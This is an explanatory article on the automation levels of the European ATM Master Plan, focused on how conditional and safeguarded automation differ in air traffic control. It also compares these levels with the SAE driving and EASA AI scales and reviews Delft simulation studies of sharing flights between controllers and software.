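# Conditional and Safeguarded Automation in Aviation: Where Human Supervision Ends

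## Air traffic control and the levels of automation

Conditional automation and safeguarded automation are the two highest of the five levels European planners use to rank automation in air traffic control. At the lower level, a system chooses and carries out actions while a human controller supervises it. At the higher level, the system acts on its own within preset limits, and the controller starts supervising when the system nears those limits. Designers and regulators often count human supervision as a layer of protection, so they need to know when a person stops supervising a system and is only on call.

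The ranking appears in SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), the programme of the European Union and its partners to modernise air traffic management (ATM) by 2045. The higher level is officially called "confined automation". The word "safeguarded" comes from the plan's description of the human's role at that level as "safeguarding".

### The controller's task

An en-route controller looks after aircraft between the climb from one airport and the descent towards another. Controllers work in an area control centre, often hundreds of kilometres from the traffic, at a screen that shows each aircraft's position, height, speed and callsign. The organisation that runs the centre, an air navigation service provider, divides its airspace into three-dimensional blocks called sectors and usually gives each sector to a team of two. The executive controller talks to the pilots,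 while the planning controller looks further ahead and agrees with neighbouring sectors on the heights at which aircraft will cross the boundary.

A pilot in controlled airspace needs a clearance from the controller to change height or route, except in an emergency or to avoid a collision. The clearance authorises a specific action, such as climbing to a given level, turning left to a given heading or flying directly to a given point. The pilot reads the clearance back, and the controller listens for mistakes.

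Most clearances are meant to keep aircraft apart by at least the separation minimum. In en-route airspace this is typically either 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically, and the vertical figure doubles above roughly 41,000 feet. One aircraft may therefore pass directly over another if the vertical distance between them is large enough. A loss of separation occurs when both distances fall below the minimum at once. This is serious, but it is still some way short of a collision.

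A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, and finding conflicts early is the core of a controller's job. Suppose two aircraft are cruising at the same altitude on tracks that cross at right angles, each at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. One is 40 miles from the crossing point and the other is 44, so the first will get there half a minute before the second. For equal speeds and a right-angled crossing, the closest distance between the two aircraft is the difference in their distances to the crossing point divided by the square root of 2. They will therefore pass within 4 ÷ 1.41, or about 2.8 miles, of each other in five and a quarter minutes. To stay at least 5 miles apart, the second aircraft would have to be about 7.1 miles farther from the crossing point than the first, instead of 4.

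The controller can turn the second aircraft so that it passes well behind the first, or move one of them to another level before the horizontal distance shrinks below 5 miles. Either change may create a conflict with a third aircraft, so the controller has to check for that too. Winds also differ from the forecast, and a heavier aircraft climbs more slowly than a lighter one of the same type, so controllers add a margin for what they cannot predict.

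A sector can hold only as many aircraft as its team can keep track of in this way, and that number largely determines the capacity of the airspace. A provider can split a busy sector in two, but smaller sectors bring more handovers and leave less room to solve conflicts, so at some point further splitting stops helping. Meanwhile, the SESAR Joint Undertaking expects flights in Europe to grow from nearly 11 million in 2019 to about 16 million in 2050. These pressures have led to interest in having machines take over some of the work.

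### What software does today

Software already does a fair amount of the work of air traffic control. In a typical centre, it merges data from radars and other sensors into one picture, matches each aircraft to its flight plan, predicts its path and passes its details to the next centre. Other tools search the predicted paths for conflicts, let the controller try out a clearance before issuing it, and flag an aircraft that strays from what its pilot has agreed to fly. There are also alarms, called safety nets, for when ordinary control has failed or is about to fail. The most important one en route is the short-term conflict alert, which warns the controller that two aircraft are about to lose separation.

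None of this software issues the clearance that resolves a conflict. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, as of 2025 the tools for detecting and resolving conflicts give controllers only limited support, and controllers still issue most clearances by voice. They can send simple en-route clearances as text messages over a data link, but pilots cannot load them directly into the aircraft's avionics. Machine learning plays a marginal role, in work that is not critical to safety, such as forecasting traffic flows or running the landside part of an airport.

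A modern control centre is full of automation, but a person makes nearly every decision about where an aircraft goes. A single scale from "manual" to "automatic" therefore describes it badly.

### Four functions, automated separately

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which has shaped most later schemes, divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

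In the crossing example, acquiring information means obtaining the two positions, heights and speeds. Analysis means predicting from these that the aircraft will pass 2.8 miles apart. Choosing an action means settling on a turn for the second aircraft rather than a descent for the first. Carrying it out means sending the clearance at the right moment and making sure the pilot has it. Today's software acquires nearly all of the information and does much of the analysis, while the controller chooses the action and does most of the work of carrying it out. An autopilot in its basic mode, by contrast, is highly automated in carrying out the action, since it holds whatever heading the pilot selects, but it has no part in choosing the heading.

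Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-point scale for the third function. It derives from one that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) reprints it in full. At point 1 the computer offers no help. At point 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at point 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at point 7 it acts first and informs the human afterwards. At point 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

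Gawron describes a shorter scale, published by Endsley and Kiris in 1995, with five levels: the human does everything; the system suggests; the system decides and acts if the human agrees; the system decides and acts unless the human vetoes; the human does nothing. The Master Plan's scale progresses in much the same way but stops before the last of these levels. A person remains in reserve even at its highest level, but that person's role is hard to define.

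According to the abstract of the 2000 paper, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". This applies to all but the lowest levels. If software chooses the action, the controller has the new task of judging that choice, and someone who was good at the old task may not be good at the new one.

### The Master Plan and its first three levels

SESAR (Single European Sky ATM Research) is the technological arm of the Single European Sky, a policy the EU began in 2004 to make air traffic management across the continent work more like one system. The SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking, a partnership of public bodies and the aviation industry, coordinates the project. Its duties include monitoring how the project is carried out and amending the Master Plan where necessary, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Proposal for a simplified and stronger master planning approach*. The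 partnership launched the current edition of the plan at Brussels Airport on 18 February 2025.

By endorsing the ATM Master Plan, member states and industry signal a commitment to work towards its aims, but they take on no legal duty to install particular equipment. The European Commission can make deployment of parts of the plan compulsory through a regulation called a Common Project, as it did with Common Project One in 2021. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also takes the plan into account when it sets its rule-making programme. CANSO (2026), the trade association of the air navigation service providers, wants the EU to reform the rules on what providers may charge airlines, so that providers can invest "in line with the ATM Master Plan". An automation level in the plan therefore steers research, investment and regulation, but it does not certify any system or authorise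 anyone to switch one on.

The plan's five levels use the four functions under the names perception, analysis, decision and execution, and add a separate rating for the authority the human operator keeps.

At level 0 (low automation), software gathers and analyses the data and prepares it for display, and the controller makes every decision. In the crossing example, the screen might show the predicted 2.8 miles, and the controller would work out the turn and issue it.

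At Level 1, decision support, software offers several options or shows the full range of workable actions, which engineers call the solution space. The controller might see every heading that takes the second aircraft safely behind the first, and would then choose and implement one. The SESAR Joint Undertaking calls the human at this level an "enhanced decision-maker".

At level 2, resolution support, the system proposes a single solution, the one it calculates to be best. The controller, now a "director", accepts it or comes up with a different one, and the system then carries out the result "when due and if safe". The software therefore determines when to send the clearance and makes a final check on whether to send it at all, but it changes nothing in the traffic without a person's prior agreement.

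At level 3 (conditional automation) and level 4 (confined or safeguarded automation), the automation acts without the human's prior agreement. In the plan, the human is a "supervisor" at level 3 and a "safeguarder" at level 4.

### A timetable to 2045

The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects European air traffic management to operate at level 0 by 2030, level 2 by 2035, and level 4 "for certain phases of flight" by 2045. It sets no milestones for levels 1 and 3, and level 3 is implied only as one of the lower levels to which operations return when traffic falls outside the scope of level 4.

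The first of these dates is modest, since the account of 2025 already comes close to level 0. Meeting the second would require a lot of progress in five years. It depends on tools such as automatic speech recognition, better wind models and path predictions that use data sent down from the aircraft, which should reduce the guesswork about climb rates and winds. These tools belong to the third of the plan's four deployment phases. When the plan appeared, providers were rolling out only 8% of the solutions available for that phase, and standardisation work was under way on another 79%.

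The date for level 4 leaves little room for delay. Earlier SESAR programmes took at least seven to ten years to bring an idea from early research to readiness for deployment, and at least another ten to fifteen to deploy it everywhere. At that pace, research begun in 2025 would be in general use between 2042 and 2050 at the earliest. SESAR Joint Undertaking wants to cut the two stages to an average of five years and a maximum of ten. Common Project One gives an idea of how far there is to go. It was first proposed in May 2013, and the last deadline for implementing it is December 2027. The plan has also slipped before. A paper of the Council of the European Union records that the four phases in the 2020 edition ran to 2040, five years less than they do now.

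The dates do not seem to have been revised in 2026, as the SESAR Joint Undertaking's website still presents the 2025 edition as the current plan. This year's work appears to be at an early stage, judging by sUAS News' *SESAR* (2026), a July report on a SESAR project called HAVEN that aims to deliver a blueprint for a future control platform. Funding is less settled than the dates. *A6 Steering Board launches 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the A6 Alliance, a group of large European service providers, put the continuation of SESAR beyond 2027 at the centre of its first board meeting of the year and called for EU money to carry out the plan.

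AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* describes a new U.S. Federal Aviation Administration platform that uses artificial intelligence to predict flight paths and warn traffic managers earlier about conflicting routes and schedules. The agency hopes to resolve many of these conflicts before takeoff. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart in the air. "Humans will separate airplanes," said Nick Daniels, the president of the controllers' union, in April 2026.

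Levels 3 and 4 are therefore mostly design targets. A few systems, on trial or in service, already act within a fixed scope, but Europe's planners do not expect its air traffic control as a whole to pass level 2 by 2035.

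## What separates level 3 from level 4

The software issues clearances without prior approval at both level 3 and level 4, so the levels differ in the controller's job. According to the chart of the levels in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's Master Plan, the level 3 supervisor monitors the system's decisions and overrides the bad ones, while the level 4 safeguarder supervises only when the system requests it. But the plan's description of human roles on the next page has the safeguarder supervising all along. The two versions require different staffing, screens and training.

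### The two definitions

| | Level 3, conditional automation | Level 4, confined (safeguarded) automation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The system selects the best solution | The system takes all decisions within a predefined scope |
| Who acts | The system, "when due and if safe" | The system, silently |
| Who watches | The human, who overrides or improves poor decisions | The human, but only once the system asks for supervision |
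| What triggers a change | The human can override a decision at any time | Outside the scope, the system requests supervision; any human intervention returns it to level 3 |
| Authority of the human | Partial | Limited |

In the earlier example of two crossing aircraft, the system might turn the second behind the first at either level. At level 3, the controller has already decided that the system should handle these two aircraft. The SESAR Joint Undertaking gives this choice to the supervisor, who "decides which aircraft should be guided by automation". A controller with fifteen aircraft might hand over nine that are cruising and keep six that are climbing through them. At level 4, the predefined scope determines which aircraft the system handles, and the controller on duty has no part in that decision.

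The condition "when due and if safe" appears in the definitions of levels 2 and 3 but not in that of level 4. The drafters probably took it for granted there. Still, at level 3 both the software and an attentive controller check that a clearance is safe. Within the scope of level 4 the controller no longer does, so if the software misses an unsafe clearance, only the pilots and the safety nets remain to catch it.

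The chart doesn't define "silently," but it most naturally means that the system neither asks for approval nor draws attention to what it does. The second aircraft turns and its track bends on the screen, but no tone sounds and no message appears. A controller who happened to be looking would see the turn but not learn the reason for it. The silence makes sense because an alert for every routine clearance would pull the controller back into supervising.

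The SESAR Joint Undertaking also explains that a level 3 supervisor might override a decision that appears sound from the system's data because the controller may have "a particular operational understanding" that the system lacks. For instance, a pilot may have mentioned over the radio that a passenger is ill and that the flight will probably divert. A level 4 system can lack the same information, and nobody is supervising it. Whoever sets the system's scope therefore has to supply such information or exclude the situations in which it matters.

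The scope ends where a task or situation becomes "too complex for automation to handle", and the system then asks the human to supervise. But under supervision, which is level 3, the system still picks the solutions and sends the clearances. Taken literally, the rule leaves the software in charge of a situation it cannot handle and relies on someone who was not watching to catch its mistakes. The description of human roles is more sensible because it allows a return to "level 3 or lower", and the levels below 3 give the decision back to the controller.

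Any intervention returns the system to level 3, presumably to stop a person and a machine from directing the same traffic without regard to each other. It is unclear whether the whole sector reverts or only the aircraft involved. Suppose a controller with fifteen aircraft in the sector grants one pilot's request for a shortcut. If the whole sector reverts, the controller now has to supervise all fifteen, and a controller who knows this may hesitate to make a small, useful correction. If only that aircraft reverts, the controller has to judge its clearances against neighbours that the system is still moving silently, which would be hard to do without watching the neighbours as well.

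The last row of the table gives the human "full" authority at levels 0 to 2, "partial" authority at level 3 and "limited" authority at level 4, without explaining these ratings. "Limited" cannot mean that the controller is locked out, because then the rule about interventions would have no purpose.

### Does the safeguarder supervise?

In describing the safeguarder, the SESAR Joint Undertaking writes that the system "operates fully autonomously under the supervision of the human". In the chart, supervision is part of level 3, whereas a level 4 system has to request it.

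If the safeguarder supervises by paying continuing attention to the system's decisions, level 4 is a harder version of level 3. The controller has to work out what each aircraft should do, notice what the system has done and compare the two, without any signal that the system has acted. One person could hardly look after more aircraft this way than at level 3. Most of the reason for moving to level 4 would therefore disappear, unless the gain came from the software's better solutions rather than from freeing the controller's time.

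A controller who is only on call as the safeguarder may turn to other work but has to stay within reach, keep up skills that the job seldom uses, and build a picture of the traffic from scratch when a request comes. The system then has to detect when it is reaching the limit of its scope, because no one else is checking. If it makes a mistake well within that scope, the controller may learn of it only when a conflict alert sounds.

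Other passages in the plan fit the on-call reading better. The SESAR Joint Undertaking wants automation that handles situations "as well as or better than when the human is involved". It expects controllers to qualify by their ability to operate the system rather than by their knowledge of particular sectors. It also expects them to serve wider areas than they do today, and they could hardly follow every clearance in those areas.

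As a compromise, the safeguarder might supervise the system's condition rather than its decisions, by checking that radar data is arriving, the software is running normally and the weather is still within the scope. This would make sense of the sentence, but "supervision" would then have a different meaning at level 4 than at level 3. A safety assessor could easily assume that the safeguarder would catch bad clearances, even though the safeguarder would not be looking for them.

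The plan also gives two accounts of what the system does at the edge of its scope. In the chart it "requests" supervision, while in the description of roles it "suggests moving back". A controller can decline a suggestion, or put it off until a phone call is over. If the system then carries on, it is acting outside its scope with nobody supervising. A request sounds firmer, but neither account covers the case in which no one answers. (The automatic return to level 3 is no help here, since it follows from an intervention and the controller has not made one.)

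The accounts also differ on timing. In the chart, the system makes the request when it is "outside the predefined scope", whereas in the description of roles it does so when it is "at risk" of leaving. At the speed in the crossing example, a warning five minutes ahead gives the controller 40 miles of flight in which to catch up, while a request at the boundary gives none. The early warning is clearly the better design, though it requires the system to predict when it will leave its scope as well as detect when it has.

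### How the wording changed

The 2020 edition of the Master Plan had six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Level 3 was already called conditional automation, level 4 was high automation, and level 5 was full automation, with no human operator. At level 3 the system could start actions on its own for some tasks, and at level 4 it could do so for most tasks. This distinction did not make clear whether controllers had to keep watching the automation.

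The 2025 edition has no level 5. Level 4 is now "confined" and is bounded by a scope instead of a share of the tasks. Each level from 1 upwards also has a named human role. These changes are an improvement because the older scale had no good way to distinguish a system that handles most tasks under constant supervision from one that handles a few tasks without supervision, and the two are very different to work with.

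The ambiguity about supervision goes back at least to the 2024 draft, in which the SESAR Joint Undertaking called the level 4 role "Safeguard". It described the system as acting autonomously "under the supervision of the human" and suggesting a move back to a lower level. By 2025 the role was called "Safeguarder", but the rest of the description was the same. The editors therefore kept the sentence through at least one round of changes, although they may not have noticed that it conflicts with the chart.

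The editors made two other changes that bear on level 4. In the draft, the scope ended when "a task" became too complex, and in the 2025 edition it ends when "a task or a situation" does. Keeping two cruising aircraft apart is the same task in clear air and among thunderstorms, but the situation differs, so the new wording lets a scope depend on conditions as well as on the type of work. The editors also lowered a target, which in the draft was significant progress by 2030 on control platforms designed for level 4. In the 2025 edition, the target is platforms designed for "level 2 and above".

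### Conditional driving

Carmakers use the word "conditional" differently. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks the automation of road vehicles from 0 to 5 in its J3016 standard. At SAE level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and corrects the car when needed. At level 3, conditional driving automation, the car does all of the driving within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed to handle. The driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals. At level 4, the car can also respond to reaching the limits of its ODD, for example by pulling over, without anyone having to intervene.

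The SAE standard's terms mark the break between levels 2 and 3. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) points out that a "driving automation system" can belong to any level from 1 to 5, but an "automated driving system" only to levels 3 to 5. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the scale to organisations' computer systems and keeps the SAE sense of "conditional", using it for systems that act "without continuous supervision" and escalate whatever falls outside their domain. In the Master Plan, by contrast, supervision is continuous under conditional automation.

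In the attention they require from the human, the Master Plan's levels 3 and 4 match SAE levels 2 and 3, if level 4 is defined as in the chart. The Master Plan's level 3 controller and the SAE level 2 driver both have to watch all the time. The Master Plan's level 4 controller and the SAE level 3 driver may both look away as long as they respond when asked. If the safeguarder has to supervise continuously, though, both of the Master Plan's levels resemble SAE level 2.

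The correction is less accurate for the machine's share of the work. At SAE level 2, the driver does part of the task because the car may be unable to recognise or react to some hazards. In the Master Plan's level 3, the system finds the solution and carries it out, and the controller is there to improve on it. A self-driving taxi on trial with a safety driver behind the wheel would be a closer match.

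The requests also differ. At SAE level 3, the request is for the driver to drive, while at level 4 in air traffic control it is for the controller to supervise as the system carries on working. The controller's task involves many aircraft instead of one car, although supervising sounds like less than driving. The driver also has to react to an obvious fault in the vehicle, such as a burst tyre, even without a request. The chart's definition of the safeguarder includes no such duty.

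The Master Plan's level 4 differs most from SAE's level 4 when the human fails to respond. At SAE level 4, a car must be able to reach a safe condition without help, for example by stopping at the roadside. Aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the nearest equivalent would be for the system to keep the aircraft already in the sector apart and accept no new ones. The Master Plan's definition of level 4 does not require this.

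### EASA's AI levels

The Master Plan's chart also matches each of its levels to a grade on a second European scale, which EASA uses for systems built with artificial intelligence. In EASA's 2023 AI roadmap, that scale has six grades, from 1A to 3B. Level 3 of the Master Plan corresponds to 2B and level 4 to 3A, while levels 0, 1 and 2 correspond to 1A, 1B and 2A. These pairings apply only to systems that use AI to reach their level. The SESAR Joint Undertaking thinks that simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI, and a level 4 system of that kind would have no EASA AI level.

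In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes its Level 2 as cooperation or collaboration, in which the AI takes decisions or actions automatically "under human oversight". Its Level 3 is "advanced automation", with "limited or no real-time human end-user intervention". The Master Plan's boundary between levels 3 and 4 therefore matches EASA's boundary between Levels 2 and 3.

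EASA seems to have changed what it means by 3A. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reported an earlier version of the scale, which divided Level 3 by whether a human could override the AI. At 3A, a human supervised the AI without being involved in every decision and could override it when safety or security required. At 3B, the human was out of the loop. Guillaume Soudain, then a senior software expert at EASA, told the magazine that 3B would need "extremely powerful safety and security analyses".

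The latest version appears in Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper on AI, which the agency published on 3 June 2026 and opened to comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), Level 3 makes room for operations in which the human end user is "either remotely present, or not present". *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of the Concept Paper, gives the grades in more detail:

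- At 2B, human and AI pursue a shared goal and communicate like teammates. The AI can select and carry out actions, but the human can override it at any moment and is still predominantly responsible.
- At 3A, the AI has full authority to decide and act. A human safeguards it from a distance and can step in when alerted.
- At 3B, no human takes part in the operation.

If the essay is accurate, the person at 3A has gone from supervising the system to answering its alerts. The Master Plan's two accounts of level 4 differ in the same way, since the description of human roles resembles the older 3A and the chart resembles the newer one. The plan may combine language from two stages of EASA's thinking, but this is a guess. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024, gave guidance for Levels 1 and 2 and left Level 3 to a later document. When the Master Plan appeared in February 2025,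 EASA had not yet proposed any guidance for the grade that the plan's level 4 referred to.

The two scales match less closely than the chart suggests. A 2B system is a teammate that shares its awareness of the situation with the human. The Master Plan's level 3 requires only that a person can watch the system and override it, so a system that gave no explanations could still qualify. "Remotely present" also fits a control centre poorly, because en-route controllers are remote from the aircraft at every level. A safeguarder might work in the same chair as a supervisor and differ in how closely they watch the system.

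With the chart's definition of level 4 and the essay's account of Proposed Issue 03, the three scales line up like this:

| Scale | The human has to watch | The human is on call | The system needs no human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master Plan | Level 3 | Level 4 | No such level |
| SAE J3016 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
| EASA AI levels | 2B | 3A | 3B |

A supplier that offers "a level 3 system" could thus mean that a person has to watch it, that a person has to be on call, or even that no person is involved.

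EASA's definitions may still change. Proposed Issue 03 is a non-binding consultation draft. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements specific to each domain of aviation.

### Are levels worth having?

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged it to abandon numbered levels altogether. The board argued that levels direct attention to the computer, when the results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. It preferred to ask who performs each function and how that division changes during a mission.

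The Master Plan partly supports this view. A controller who hands nine aircraft to the automation and keeps six is running one sector at two levels. The plan's 2045 goal for level 4 is also hard to test because it also allows lower levels, so a centre that ran at level 4 for one quiet hour a night could claim to have met it.

A higher level does not always mean a more capable or riskier system. One level 4 system might separate pairs of cruising aircraft in a single sector at night, while another might run a busy sector all day. Both are level 4 because the level does not measure how broad a system's scope is. A level 3 system in crowded airspace could have to make far harder decisions than the level 4 system that works at night.

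EASA recommends that regulators ask what task a system supports, where its domain ends, what it should not be used for, and whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The agency warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". A level can define the human's intended role, but whether anyone can perform it depends on the traffic, the screen, the shift and the person.

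The levels are still useful for planning. A control platform takes years to develop and may stay in service for decades, so its designers need to know early whether users will be monitoring the traffic or waiting for the system to request help. That affects the displays, alerts, staffing and training. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects controller licensing and system certification to change along with the levels, and a common scale allows dozens of providers and suppliers to prepare for the same change. The 2025 scale also partly answers the Defense Science Board's complaint, since it defines the human's role at each level as well as the machine's.

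A level number is most useful when it comes with a task and a scope. A provider can test "Level 4 for crossing conflicts between cruising aircraft in this sector at night" and start planning a roster from it. To finish the roster, the provider also has to know whether the safeguarder may look away, but the Master Plan's chart and its description of human roles differ on this.

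## How a predefined scope is set and monitored

A provider that wants "Level 4 for crossing conflicts between cruising aircraft in this sector at night" has to turn that phrase into conditions a computer can check. "Cruising" needs a limit on how far an aircraft may climb or descend, and "at night" needs start and end times. The phrase also leaves out thunderstorms, failed radios and many other conditions that could make the work too hard for the software.

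### What goes into a scope

A scope starts with a block of airspace and a phase of flight, usually cruise, because cruising aircraft have the most predictable paths. The scope also needs limits on traffic. A count of aircraft is not enough, since twelve on parallel routes can be less work to manage than six climbing through one another's altitudes. Weather matters mainly because pilots fly around storms, which makes their paths less predictable. Each aircraft needs the right equipment, above all a data link if the software is to send clearances without speaking. The scope must also state how old or inaccurate position data can be before the software stops relying on it.

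Some events should end silent action regardless of other conditions. A pilot who loses radio contact sets the aircraft's transponder to code 7600, and a pilot with an emergency sets 7700, so software can detect both. It can't easily detect that a pilot has mentioned a smell of smoke over the radio but has not yet declared an emergency. A condition is useful only if the system receives some signal of it, and the provider depends on a person to notice everything else and intervene.

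In the March 2024 issue of its Concept Paper, EASA describes operating conditions in two parts. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole system and includes geography and weather. The operational design domain (ODD) covers a component built with machine learning. It refines the OD to the level of detail developers need to select training data and to monitor the data the component receives in service.

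Suppose the system includes a learned component that predicts how fast aircraft climb. The OD might include any airliner with a data link, while the ODD would list the aircraft types, weights and air temperatures that the training data cover. A new type of airliner could be inside the OD but outside the ODD. Everything would look normal to the controller, but the predicted climb rates might be wrong.

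EASA also expects developers to link limits that depend on each other. For example, a sector might allow twelve automated aircraft in clear weather but only six with storms nearby. Developers should also describe degraded modes, in which the system is not performing as expected. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on getting from the OD to the ODD, which involves turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for its learned components.

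The terms also vary between fields. EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* summarizes a scale that an international group of regulators drew up for drones. According to this summary, an ODD can describe a whole operation, a single aircraft or one function. A supplier's "ODD" may therefore be what EASA calls an OD.

The predefined scope should be smaller than the OD because the software keeps issuing clearances after a return to level 3. Outside the scope but within the OD, the software can still do the work, but a controller has to watch it.

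### Dividing the work by task, flight or sector

The provider also has to decide which part of the work the automation takes. The choice largely determines what happens when two aircraft conflict.

If the provider divides the work by task, software does the same jobs for every aircraft. It might detect all the conflicts and propose solutions, leaving the controller to choose. Every conflict then involves both the software and the controller, though never a mix of automated and human-handled aircraft. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, argue that this often saves little work, because judging a proposed solution may take a controller as long as finding one. If the software also carries out solutions, the provider has to prevent it from working on a conflict that the controller is already solving. EASA's principle is that the human or the system may have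 a task, but never both at once.

If the provider divides the work by flight, the software has full control of the simple flights and the controller handles the rest. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, is developing such a system. The main difficulty is mixed conflicts, which involve one aircraft controlled by the software and one handled by the controller. A controller who must resolve every mixed conflict may turn one aircraft when it would have been easier to start the other's descent early. But if the software resolves them, it may move its aircraft just as the controller moves the other, and the software and the controller may keep reacting to each other's changes.

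De Rooij and colleagues suggest preventing most mixed conflicts by assigning aircraft that are likely to interact either all to the controller or all to the automation. For the remaining conflicts, an algorithm could work out which aircraft needs the smaller change and alert the controller if that aircraft is under their control.

Dividing traffic by sector moves mixed conflicts to the sector boundary. Neighbouring centres already have letters of agreement, which set standing rules such as the height at which aircraft cross between sectors, and an automated sector could follow the same rules. Conflicts close to the boundary would still need coordination. Dividing by time, with software handling a whole sector at night, avoids mixed conflicts within the sector during those hours. In the morning, however, controllers have to take over every aircraft at once, including any that the software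 is still separating.

### The Delft experiments

In a 2024 study, researchers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) tested dividing traffic between controllers and software flight by flight. Six controllers from Maastricht each handled the same 104 simulated flights over about an hour and a half. The software suggested automating all of the flights, none of them, or a subset chosen either by how much they had to climb or descend or by the sector they entered first. The controllers could ignore the suggestions and move flights between themselves and the software at any time.

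Most of the controllers ignored the suggestions. They left flights to the automation for 77% of total flight time but still issued 51% of the clearances. The software could not send an aircraft on a shortcut, so controllers would take over a flight, send it direct to a later point on its route, and hand it back, often within a minute. Three of the six controllers rejected dividing the work by sector because they thought the choice should depend on the traffic. One controller was surprised by a conflict alert for an automated aircraft that had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft" (automated flights were shown in blue).

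*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025) later compared two ways of choosing which flights to automate. Fourteen Maastricht controllers worked the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, once under each scheme. One scheme assigned the software any aircraft with less than 5,000 feet to climb or descend, as well as arrivals to and departures from Amsterdam. The other used an advance simulation to find pairs of aircraft that would come within 10 nautical miles of each other, and assigned both aircraft in a pair to either the controller or the software. The controllers could not change the allocation and had to resolve for themselves all conflicts between an aircraft they handled and one the software handled.

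| | Allocation by traffic flow | Allocation by predicted interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flights automated, first 20 minutes | 52% | 55% |
| Short-term conflict alerts, all 14 runs | 8 | 0 |
| Height clearances per controller, first 20 minutes | 33 | 41 |
| Controllers who preferred it (three had no preference) | 2 | 9 |

The eight alerts came from eight different controllers and had one main cause. A letter of agreement requires aircraft bound for Amsterdam to be down to 25,000 feet by 10 miles before a point near the Dutch border. The software lacked this rule and brought them down only at the point itself, into the path of a westbound flight. When the work was divided by predicted interaction, controllers handled the Amsterdam arrivals and brought them down earlier. The difference in alerts therefore reflects the missing rule at least as much as how the work was divided.

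With allocation by flow, most of the pairs of aircraft that controllers checked for conflicts were mixed. With allocation by interaction, they checked significantly fewer mixed pairs and more pairs of their own aircraft, which is stronger evidence for this method. Its effect on workload is uncertain, because controllers reported significantly less work only in the last five minutes, when allocation by flow happened to leave them with 63% of the flights instead of 46%. Total distance flown hardly differed between the two methods.

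The conditions favoured the automation. There was no wind or voice radio, and pilots always responded after 10 seconds. The allocation also came from a simulation of the complete traffic sample, whereas a working system would have to predict interactions as new aircraft arrived.

Controllers' judgments of a flight's complexity should be easiest to predict at the extremes. In another of de Rooij's experiments, controllers largely agreed on which individual flights were very simple or very complex, and differed more about those in between. De Rooij recommends leaving the doubtful flights to the controller, because handling a simple flight by hand is less of a problem than automating a complex one too soon.

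Verkade (2026), in *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control*, built an algorithm that assigns incoming flights to the human or the automation, mainly by how many interactions it predicts for each flight. In simulations with real traffic data, it consistently gave the more complex flights to the human. But when two professional controllers tried it, they reassigned many flights by hand and reported low trust in both the algorithm and the automation. Two participants are too few to support firm conclusions, though they behaved much like the six in 2024.

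### A scope for one sector at night

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that no system yet automates controllers' decision-making, so the following scope is hypothetical. The scope covers cruising aircraft in one en-route sector and divides the work by flight. The last column lists the stricter conditions for returning to silent action after leaving the scope.

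| Condition | Applies to | Limit for silent action | To return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Sector | 23:00 to 05:00 | Same |
| Number of aircraft | Sector | No more than 12 in the next 20 minutes | No more than 10 |
| Flights leaving the scope | Sector | No more than 2 in any 20 minutes | None predicted for 20 minutes |
| Height | Flight | 35,000 to 39,000 feet, with no planned change above 2,000 feet | Same |
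| Thunderstorms | Flight | At least 20 nautical miles away | At least 30 for 5 minutes |
| Aircraft the controller handles | Flight | At least 10 nautical miles or 2,000 feet away | At least 15 nautical miles or 2,000 feet |
| Data link | Flight | Pilot replies within 60 seconds | Three prompt replies in a row |
| Position data | Flight | Update at least every 10 seconds | 5 minutes without a gap |
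| Excluded events | Sector | No emergency or radio failure | Controller confirms the event is over |

At 01:20, an airliner is crossing the sector at 37,000 feet and 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. It meets all the conditions, but the system predicts that in twelve and a half minutes, after another 100 miles, it will come within 20 miles of a line of thunderstorms. The system requests supervision ten minutes before a predicted exit, so it should do so at 01:22:30. If it checked only the current conditions, it would make no request until 01:32:30, when the aircraft was already at the 20-mile limit.

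At 01:21, the pilot sees the storm on the aircraft's weather radar and sends a message asking to turn 30 degrees left. The new heading would keep the aircraft 25 miles from the storm, which is acceptable. But in about four minutes it would bring the aircraft within 6 miles of another aircraft that the controller is climbing through the same height. Six miles is enough to avoid a loss of separation, but it breaks the 10-mile condition.

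Granting the request would take the aircraft out of the system's scope in less than four minutes instead of eleven and a half. The system should therefore check each new clearance against its scope before sending it. This one fails the check, so the system passes the request to the controller while the aircraft is still on its old route. The controller, who now handles the flight, can approve the turn and stop the other aircraft's climb, or offer a turn to the right.

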